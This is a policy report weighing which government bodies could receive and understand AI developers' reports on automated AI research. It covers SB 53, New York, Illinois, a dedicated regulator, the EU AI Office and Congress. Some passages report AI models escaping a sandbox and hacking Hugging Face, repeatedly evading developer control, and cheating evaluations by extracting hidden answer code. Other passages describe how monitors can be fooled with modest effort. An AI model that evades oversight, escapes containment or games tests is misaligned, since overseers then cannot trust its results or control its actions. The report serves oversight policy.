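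Most of the reports would be confidential whichever body received them, and the congressional intelligence committees have long experience of overseeing secret programmes. But the members of Congress writing AI legislation mostly sit on other committees. If an intelligence agency classified its findings, those members might be allowed to read them but not to explain in public why a new law was necessary. The statute would need to require an unclassified version for the committees that handle AI, as well as the annual public summary that Americans for Responsible Innovation has proposed.

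The Super Intelligence Force is subject to fewer checks than the agencies are. No statute created it, and it answers to the president and his chief of staff. Kupor has said that the government should verify what companies tell it and not "sit around and wait", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, but the task force has no inspectors of its own. It also has not announced what will happen to the companies' reports after it delivers its recommendations in February, or who would hold them if a later president dissolved the task force.

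## The case for state offices

The White House had no statute to support its demand for incident reports from AI developers in October 2026, but California already had a reporting law. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires the largest developers to tell a state office about the risks of using their models internally. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, but Congress has not. Governor Gavin Newsom's office stressed in September that no federal law makes AI companies report dangerous incidents, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, calls it absurd for federal politicians to leave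 AI unregulated and also tell the states not to act.

Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, identified California and the federal government as the two jurisdictions best able to bind the leading developers, many of which have their headquarters in California. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, all three state laws cover any developer whose models people in the state can use, so a company could not escape them by moving.

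A state recipient is also outside the president's control. The Commerce Secretary could narrow CAISI's work without asking Congress, and a future president could dissolve the Super Intelligence Force, but neither could dismiss a Californian official or tell her which reports to ignore. Los Angeles Times' *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has threatened to challenge state AI laws in court, but had given no sign of doing so by June 2026. State officials still answer to politicians, in California's case a governor whose budget has moved from deficit to surplus with the help of AI investment, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

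### What developers send to California

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. They must do this every three months unless they give Cal OES another reasonable schedule in writing.

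The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Evasion of control covers much of what people fear from automated research. But the summary describes whatever assessment the company made, using a method it chose. The developer in the invented example, whose staff went from examining 20% of the agents' changes to 6%, could conclude in good faith that agents editing research code won't cause a disaster on this scale, and its summary would not have to mention either figure.

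SB 53 also gives Cal OES few duties regarding the summaries. The office must provide a confidential channel for them, let only staff with a specific need to know read them, and protect them from intruders. By contrast, it must review the incident reports that developers submit and account for them in an annual report, and it may send them to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. The provisions on incident reports don't mention the summaries, so an official who found an alarming summary would have no stated duty to respond and no express permission to show it to anyone outside the office.

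Every developer above the computing threshold must report incidents within 15 days of discovery. Three of the four reportable categories involve actual harm: death or injury from interference with model weights, death or injury from loss of control, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Under the fourth, a developer must report a model that deceives it to subvert its controls or monitoring, even if no one is harmed. This applies only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it.

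The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that these categories may catch few events. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report it, because the law covers only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. This conclusion leaves out the deception category. It also reads the exclusion too broadly, since the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception and OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. OpenAI's duty to report therefore depends on whether the agents deceived the company to get around its controls, and on how much that raised the risk of a catastrophe. Newsom evidently thought the definition was too narrow. His September order asked for proposals to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents",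 according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### Why California chose an emergency office

A California State Assembly committee analysis briefly explains the choice of Cal OES by saying that the state should track severe or high-risk events and address them in time. Cal OES coordinates the response to earthquakes and wildfires, so it has people on duty at all hours who know whom to call in each county. It also runs the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which helps public bodies defend their networks.

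Expert advice had made it easier to use an existing body. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), by the governor's working group on AI, recommended an AI incident reporting system similar to those in aviation and health care. According to the report, such a system "does not necessarily require AI-specific regulatory authority or tools" (quoted in Mondaq, *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*). This advice was probably welcome, since the governor had vetoed a stricter AI safety bill the year before.

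However, the law doesn't guarantee that Cal OES will hear about an emergency first. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police or another public safety agency. Cal OES is sure to receive only reports that may take 15 days and summaries that arrive every few months, and having a duty officer available around the clock doesn't help with reading the summaries.

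Cal OES has built a secure portal for both kinds of filing, which members of the public can also use to report incidents, according to its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The number of reports received so far is unconfirmed. From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The first report may be very short because few events qualify. It doesn't have to cover the summaries, so readers might learn that no developer reported an incident in 2026 but not whether any had filed a summary.

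The state can also learn about internal research from employees. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents if they report well-founded concerns about a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General or a federal authority. Such an employee could reveal that a company's summary had left out the worrying part of an assessment. From 2027, the Attorney General must also produce an anonymised annual report on these warnings.

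### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, creates an office within the state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services, to oversee large developers and receive their reports. Developers fund the office through assessments, much as banks and insurers pay for their supervision. They had to begin registering in November 2026, and must report a safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. The office can write regulations and must issue annual reports. It is unconfirmed whether it will also receive regular summaries on internal use, as Cal OES does.

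A financial regulator is better suited to receiving these reports than it may seem. Examiners at New York's Department of Financial Services read confidential filings and ask questions when a figure changes between quarters, and since 2017 the department has required financial companies to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. It also has a source of funding that doesn't compete with wildfire response. It would still need to hire people who understand how AI agents do research.

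Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. OpenAI endorsed the bill. Mondaq describes California's law as a model for it, but Illinois also requires an annual independent audit of each large developer. An auditor with access to a company's records could learn much more about internal research than an official who receives a summary. The state body that will receive incident reports is unconfirmed.

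| State | Recipient | What developers must provide | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (in force) | Cal OES | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments of internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Cal OES reviews incident reports; only the Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Registration; incident reports within 72 hours | The office can write regulations; the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
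| Illinois (signed July 2026) | Unconfirmed | Incident reports; annual independent audits | Unconfirmed |

### What the states have done so far

There is no public evidence that a state recipient has acted on a developer's report. New York's law has not yet taken effect. California's reports are confidential and exempt from its public-records law, so Cal OES could have acted on one without the public knowing. However, the state's best-known action against a developer does not appear to have resulted from such a report.

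On 16 November 2026 Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and related incidents, having opened his own investigation and served the company with a subpoena in September. OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the complaint as reported in KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). That was more than the company had disclosed publicly. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes the claims as public nuisance and unfair competition. Press accounts of the case mention no report to Cal OES. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it would keep sharing information with Bonta's office.

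The suit is good evidence that a state can make a developer hand over information the public has never seen. It gives little support to the reporting system, because Bonta used a subpoena after the damage was done, and his office says OpenAI still hasn't answered its detailed questions. If developers had been required to report every loss of control during testing, Cal OES might have noticed the pattern before the attack.

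Other states have also asked OpenAI for answers directly. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announces a joint demand by 15 states. There is less evidence of SB 53's penalties being enforced. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI said it believed it had complied, and the California Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

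### Trust, verification and the November proposals

*Regulating the Frontier*, John Bailey's study of the state laws, published by the American Enterprise Institute in autumn 2026, argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This argument is strongest for the safety frameworks that companies publish, because anyone can compare them with what the companies do. It is weaker for confidential summaries, because only a handful of officials are in a position to notice any problems.

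The Carnegie Endowment's report, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes the thinking behind SB 53. Because companies hold most of the expertise, the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies then verify their claims. Carnegie expects California's first decisions to shape its practice for years, including those about which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks should be and how to triage incident information. It says the state will also need stronger evaluation, enough information about serious incidents, and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

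So far, Cal OES mostly has to trust what developers report. SB 53 gives it no power to demand the assessment behind a summary, inspect a company's computers or question an engineer. The penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under the law.

On 18 November a panel of four experts convened by Newsom proposed that developers report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days and disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The computing disclosure is close to the central figure in the August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its own successors and order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News'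 *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December, and any that pass will go to the next governor, Xavier Becerra. If legislators adopt the computing disclosure, they will have to consider whether an emergency office is still the right recipient.

### Clearances, expertise and the view from Sacramento

State offices have few people with security clearances. Some emergency and cybersecurity staff hold them so that federal agencies can warn them about threats, but the federal government decides who gets one, and a state that had quarrelled with the White House over AI might struggle to obtain more. The shortage matters little for most reports on internal research, because a company's account of its own work isn't classified just because it is sensitive. It would matter if a developer found that a model could help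 design a nuclear weapon, because the state could not check the finding without classified information that it isn't allowed to see.

The lack of AI expertise is a bigger handicap for reading periodic reports. Cal OES has begun to recruit experts, including Michael Chen, who helped write the Carnegie report while at the University of Oxford. But another of the report's writers has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI, so the state is competing with the companies it oversees for these people.

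California also plans to rely on outside auditors. Two September 2026 laws create a credential for "independent verification organizations" and will require AI auditors to register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration was due to become compulsory in 2029, but Newsom has moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. The auditors' independence is a concern. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories, and the November panel suggested that officials might assign auditors to developers. Outside auditors also might not be able to help Cal OES interpret the summaries, because SB 53 reserves them for personnel with a specific need to know, and it is unclear whether an outside auditor would qualify.

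A state office also lacks the intelligence to tell whether an incident is part of a foreign operation. The NSA might link a theft of model weights to an earlier intrusion, but Cal OES would know only about the theft. It might not even learn of that, because SB 53 makes the theft of weights reportable in its own right only if it causes death or injury. Supporters of state reporting can answer that Cal OES may forward incident reports to the federal government, which can add what it knows. The legislature could strengthen this answer by requiring developers to report every theft of weights and by letting Cal OES forward the summaries on internal use as well.

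## The case for a dedicated regulator

The agencies considered so far all have other responsibilities. BIS licenses exports, the Energy Department maintains nuclear weapons, and California's emergency office prepares for earthquakes. Congress could instead create a regulator that oversees only advanced AI. The statute could give it BIS's power to demand records, a national laboratory's freedom to set salaries, and funding from developers' fees, as New York has arranged for its new office. An examiner there could follow the same few companies for years and would notice when one changed its explanation for a figure.

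Anthropic came close to proposing a dedicated regulator in June 2026. Its policy framework, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, calls for regulatory authority "with teeth". Developers would share details of their security with a "designated agency" on request. They would also have channels for telling the agency about distillation attacks, in which an outsider copies a model by training another one on its answers.

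The main objection is that a new agency takes years to build, while internal research changes within months. In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*. He points out that in four years AI models have gone from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A new agency would start with even less in place than OpenAI's plan, and the Institute for Security and Technology wrote that most of what that plan needs to function does not exist yet.

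A new regulator could take a year to start work. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau took over its main powers a year later, and the Senate did not confirm a director until 2013. On the same schedule, an AI regulator created in mid-2027 would open in mid-2028. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, says there is growing evidence that companies could fully automate AI research as soon as 2027. If so, the regulator would open after the change it was meant to monitor. Researchers disagree about that forecast, but even if automation came more slowly, there would be several quarters of rapid change with no agency to receive the reports.

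Hiring would take time too. CNAS (2025), a national-security think tank, found that technical expertise in advanced AI was concentrated in a few companies and that the government was trying to catch up. A new regulator would have to recruit from those companies while competing with CAISI and the states.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, opposes creating a new agency at all. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes him calling such a body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He expects models to be held up waiting for tests while China catches up, and he expects "regulatory capture", in which the largest companies bend the rules to keep out smaller ones. Delay is a serious objection to requiring approval before release, but it has little force against a body that only receives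 reports, because a developer can file a quarterly report and carry on working. Start-ups would also bear little of the burden if, as in ARI's August 2026 blueprint, only a handful of companies had to file.

### Building on CAISI

Congress could save time by turning CAISI into the regulator. The first step would be the AI Security and Innovation Act, the House Science Committee's bill to write CAISI into law and set up a study of moving it out of NIST. According to Transformer, the study would consider whether to make CAISI a standalone agency within Commerce and whether it needs new powers and more money.

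Some members wanted the bill to give CAISI closer to $100 million a year, but it provides $20 million, the ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. CAISI already had about $15 million in 2026, including part of a loan from a government technology fund. Charlie Bullock told Transformer that the increase would let CAISI do its current work "maybe a little bit better".

The $100 million figure came from the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June 2026. Besides moving CAISI within Commerce, the draft would have it license and oversee the private organisations that audit developers. Each leading developer would need a licensed auditor but would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations, so CAISI would gain power over the auditors but not the developers.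 For example, a developer could reject an auditor's advice to slow down if the auditor noticed that staff were reviewing far fewer of the agents' changes.

The draft shows why creating a regulator takes so long. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), it ran to 269 pages and, as a single bill, would have gone to as many as eight House committees. It was split into 11 bills. The Science Committee approved the ones it received, but by 17 September none had reached the House floor.

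### The FRONTIER Act

The draft's safety rules became a separate bill, H.R. 9925, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. Obernolte introduced it on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill's requirements grow with the size of the developer and include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports.

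The FRONTIER Act doesn't create a new agency. The Commerce Department would license the auditors and could suspend a model's development, so it would likely receive the incident reports too. The office within Commerce that would receive them is unconfirmed. CAISI is plausible, since the earlier draft had it licensing the auditors, but BIS has more enforcement experience. The choice would matter much more if Trahan succeeds in adding disclosures on self-improving AI, because developers would expect the two offices to treat them very differently.

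Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent auditing and supports the bill, praises it for setting one standard, "the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk". Competing auditors would develop their own methods for judging whether a company met it, and the government could revoke the licence of an auditor whose work failed in practice. This would let the methods change faster than a regulator could rewrite its rules. It would also leave the most detailed knowledge of internal research with private auditors, each of whom might see only one or two companies. To compare the companies, Commerce would need the auditors' underlying figures, measured the same way.

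Fathom also wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". Reports on internal research would mostly support early action, since a gradual fall in human review rarely proves that a catastrophe is near.

### Amodei's waiting period

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) sets out five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier of AI. The essay is an outline, and no member of Congress has introduced it as a bill.

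The speed limit would bar a developer that finishes a model with significantly greater capabilities from using it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A "qualified agency" could extend this waiting period substantially. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the passage that describes these terms. It is unconfirmed whether the agency would be a new body or an existing one. Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and may lengthen it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

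The initial waiting period would have a modest effect. Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with wide uncertainty. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is short because researchers keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Both estimates come from the same model of AI progress, built by the AI Futures Project, so their rough agreement adds little confidence. If they are roughly right, the power to extend the wait matters more than its initial length.

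Suppose a developer finishes a much stronger model on 1 March and must wait 60 days, until 30 April, before using it. The agency must decide by then whether to extend the wait. The developer's latest quarterly filing wouldn't give it enough information, because the filing describes research that older models did. The agency would need tests of how well the new model does research, and computing records to check that no team had started using it early. An agency with this power would therefore need reports on internal research, some of them more often than once a quarter.

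Amodei also thinks the government should be able to block internal training or use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, through "a well-defined administrative process". Under the draft bill that Anthropic had shown to Congress a few weeks earlier, the Commerce Department would have needed a federal judge's approval to do this. The essay leaves more of the decision to officials, who would need good evidence from inside the company. Lifland supports the power but expects contested judgement calls, because the science of assessing these risks is still weak.

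Critics who want stricter limits would also need a government body to receive companies' reports. Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which an agency could enforce only if it knew how much they were using. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban superintelligent AI. To enforce a ban, someone would still have to check what the companies were building.

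### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a body of this kind. The European Commission set up its AI Office in early 2024 to oversee the general-purpose models covered by the EU AI Act, though other parts of the office promote European AI. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021 but could not enforce its rules on these models until 2 August 2026, about two and a half years after the office opened.

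The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the ARI blueprint. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the provider learns that it will, so the AI Office can learn about a model before its training ends. The provider must also assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents.

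OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed a voluntary code of practice that fills in the details. Signatories send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each new model, normally before release. The code lists the ability to automate AI research among the capabilities they should consider. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a model copying its own weights out of the company.

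The European rules fit purely internal models less well, because the Act applies to models placed on the EU market. A recital, which guides courts in reading the law, excludes a provider's own model if the company uses it for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A developer might keep its strongest model private and use it only to write training code for the next commercial one. Its lawyers could call that an internal process, and the AI Office could answer that the commercial model would not exist without that work. Even if the office won, neither the Act nor the code would require the developer to report regularly on how much research its AI systems carry out.

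Since August the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and order a provider to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for incorrect answers to a request for information. The Act doesn't require the Commission to publish its requests for information, and what it has asked for so far is unconfirmed. In 2025 the Commission said the AI Office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and policy officials. The current number of staff is unconfirmed, as is the number who can examine a leading model.

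The AI Office is therefore good evidence that a government can set up a specialised body to receive reports and give it real powers. There is no public evidence yet that the Office has learned much about automated research by using those powers.

### Congress as a recipient

Congress could also request information from developers directly. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* argues that the threat from automated AI R&D is significant and urgent enough for Congress to act decisively. A joint select committee is a temporary committee with members from both chambers. Congress can create one by concurrent resolution, which the president cannot veto, and give it subpoena power.

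Such a committee could begin work within weeks. Wiblin suggests questions to ask company staff under oath, including which models their companies are training, how much computing power they are using, and what evidence Anthropic has that further self-improvement is safe. The answers would overlap with a periodic report, and the committee could ask for them again each quarter.

The Joint Committee on Taxation is a precedent for sending confidential business information to Congress. It employs its own economists and lawyers, and its staff may examine tax returns. But it is a permanent committee with a long-established staff, while a select committee ends with the Congress that created it unless the next one renews it. If the committee ended, someone would have to take charge of the companies' secrets. Committees can also choose to publish what they hold, as the House Ways and Means Committee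 did with Donald Trump's tax returns in December 2022.

Congress is better suited to being notified of reports than to receiving the reports themselves. Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act takes this approach and requires the Commerce Department to alert congressional leaders and committee chairs. A committee chair cannot order a developer to stop an experiment, and may have no one on staff who can interpret a computing log. But she can ask the agency what it has done about a warning, which makes it harder for officials to ignore one.

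### The proposals after the November elections

According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. If every Democrat voted for a bill to create a regulator, it would still need the votes of four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a veto by President Trump would take 11 Republican senators and 40 Republican representatives. Trump opposes binding rules on AI, so a regulator with strong powers remains unlikely unless he changes his mind or many Republicans vote against him.

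Federal AI legislation had largely stalled as of 30 November, according to Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Obernolte had hoped for a November hearing on the FRONTIER Act and a December floor vote on a combined package, but neither is confirmed. Senator Maria Cantwell, who could return as chair of the Senate Commerce Committee in January, published her own framework in October. It puts NIST in charge of the standards and would require reports when developers lose control of autonomous agents, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*.

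| Proposal | Body in charge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI, in NIST pending a study | Science Committee approved it in June; lapses in January |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, elsewhere in Commerce | Discussion draft, since split into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce; office unconfirmed | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; lapses in January |
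| Amodei's principles | A "qualified agency" | Essay; no bill |
| Cantwell's framework | NIST for standards | Framework; no bill |
| Joint select committee | Congress | Think-tank proposal |

Funding may be easier to obtain than powers. Wiblin suggests adding money for CAISI to a bill that the president would find hard to veto, such as the annual defence bill. He also sees weaker signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win enough votes to override a veto.

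Congress could combine these steps by naming CAISI as the interim recipient and setting a date for a new regulator to take over its files and staff. The consumer bureau began in a similar way, with functions and employees from seven existing agencies. Developers could start filing within months, and the regulator would open with an archive and tested measurement rules. But if Congress never funded the regulator, CAISI would keep receiving compulsory reports without the power to act on them. Congress could guard against this in the statute by giving Commerce the power to examine developers from the start and transferring that power to the new agency when it opened.

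## Whether the recipient can understand the reports

An interim recipient such as CAISI could begin collecting filings within months, but this would achieve little unless someone there could tell a worrying figure from a harmless one. That is difficult because the figures depend heavily on how the developer defined and counted the work.

### Anthropic's automation index

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic plans to publish such figures regularly so that governments and outside researchers can better see how fast the work is moving. The announcement is the closest public equivalent to a periodic report on automated AI R&D.

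The scale comes from the research group Epoch AI, whose *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides the work of an AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5. At level 3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the result. At level 5 it needs little or no human involvement. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective".

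Anthropic supplied the task list and the ratings. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them under 542 headings. Claude then investigated how staff did the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings.

A competent reader would ask how much each task counts. An engineer can repair a broken test in an hour, while planning a training run may take a team weeks. If both count equally, the 26% could consist mostly of small repairs.

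The same reader would also ask who checked the model that assigned the levels. More than 90% of the work had reached level 3 or higher by August, so slightly more lenient ratings could move a lot of it to level 4. If 26 tasks in every 100 were at level 4 and 65 were at level 3, moving a fifth of the level 3 tasks up to level 4 would raise the index from 26% to 39% with no change in the research. To test for this, the recipient could ask staff to rate a random sample of their own tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It should also ask how Anthropic produced the February figure, because a list based on July's records might omit work that had disappeared since February.

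Other measures can help check the index. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time, among other things. If Claude really leads a quarter of the work, researchers should be spending less time doing tasks and more time supervising them.

The August blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation avoids the judge by using computing power as its central measure, but computing shares are easy to misread too. In one week of July, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its computing power for AI R&D to safety work. IT之家 reports the company's warning that this share doesn't show the total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing than training a leading model. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes the computing as going to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. An official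 who made the same mistake might compare the 6% with another company's figure for monitoring alone and draw the wrong conclusion.

Anthropic also reported that its monitoring system checked more than a billion agent decisions in August and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and a person sees about 50 of them. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents behaved well or that the monitor missed bad behavior. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a researcher who played an AI model and disabled or fooled existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A competent recipient would therefore ask Anthropic whether its monitor has access to the agents' reasoning, how many staged attacks it catches, and what a random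 sample of the unread flagged transcripts would contain.

### METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol

Capability tests, which the recipient would need to read alongside the filings, raise similar problems. METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

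METR's standard method counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting the attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because no data remained for several informative long tasks. METR considered none of these estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark results from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model would not enable fully automated AI R&D.

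If a filing gave only the 11.3-hour figure, an untrained official would probably accept it. Someone who knew the method would ask how many attempts involved cheating, whether the model could have solved those tasks honestly, and how the developer had worded the instructions, since METR believes the wording can affect the rate of cheating. The recipient should also ask about the cheating itself, because a company whose research agents take shortcuts like these may be getting false results from its experiments. That could concern the recipient more than the exact time horizon.

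### A review that found real errors

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* is a good example of what expert reading can achieve. It covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. The review explains that Opus 4.6 had scored too highly on most tests of autonomy for them to be useful, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

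In its original review, METR (2026) found that the survey provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and the answer options were too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. More seriously, Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and other evidence since the model's release supported that conclusion.

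A careful reader who didn't know the subject might have found the miscounted answer, but noticing what the argument had left out required expertise. Establishing that the conclusion was still right required other evidence.

Experts also disagree with each other. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that if the code was as good as before, coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. He noted that others at METR disagreed.

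Staff surveys are even harder to interpret. Users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the informal polls behind this figure as very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and a faster individual doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)). In a separate survey by METR (2026), people reported working a median of three times as fast with AI tools but producing a median of only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. A recipient with a single expert would get only one interpretation of figures like these, so it needs at least two, who should record their disagreements.

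### Budgets, staff and pay

Published comparisons of CAISI's and UK AISI's budgets conflict, apparently because they treat a loan differently. Transformer says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding, but its total of about $15 million for CAISI includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan. Associated Press counts only CAISI's $10 million appropriation and puts its budget at about one-eighth of UK AISI's. The two ratios imply similar British budgets, just under $90 million and about $80 million. The British government's own 2025 figure of £66 million a year falls between them at recent exchange rates.

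| Candidate | Budget | Staff | Pay ceiling | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | About $15m in 2026, including the loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | Civil-service scale, just under $200,000 | Two directors left in 2026; acting director since |
| UK AISI | £66m a year (2025) | More than three times CAISI's | About £145,000 in 2025 advertisements for senior technical posts | Unconfirmed |
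| BIS | $191m in fiscal 2025, for all its work | Number of AI specialists unconfirmed | Civil-service scale | Unconfirmed |
| Energy Department laboratories | No budget for reading reports | Over 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers across the department (2024) | Contractors set pay, within what the department accepts | Unconfirmed |
| NSA | Classified | Classified | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
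| CISA | About $3bn in fiscal 2025, for all its work | Number of AI specialists unconfirmed | Special cyber pay scheme can exceed the civil-service scale | Lost about a third of its staff in 2025 |
| State offices | New York: developers' fees; California: unconfirmed | California has begun to recruit AI experts | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| New federal regulator | Congress would decide | None yet | Congress could exempt it from the civil-service scale | None yet |
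| EU AI Office | Unconfirmed | More than 125 (2025) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

The large budgets in this table are weak evidence of who could understand the reports, because BIS spends its money on export controls and CISA on defending networks. The most useful comparison would be the number of people at each body who could question a team that trains leading models, but no candidate has published that number.

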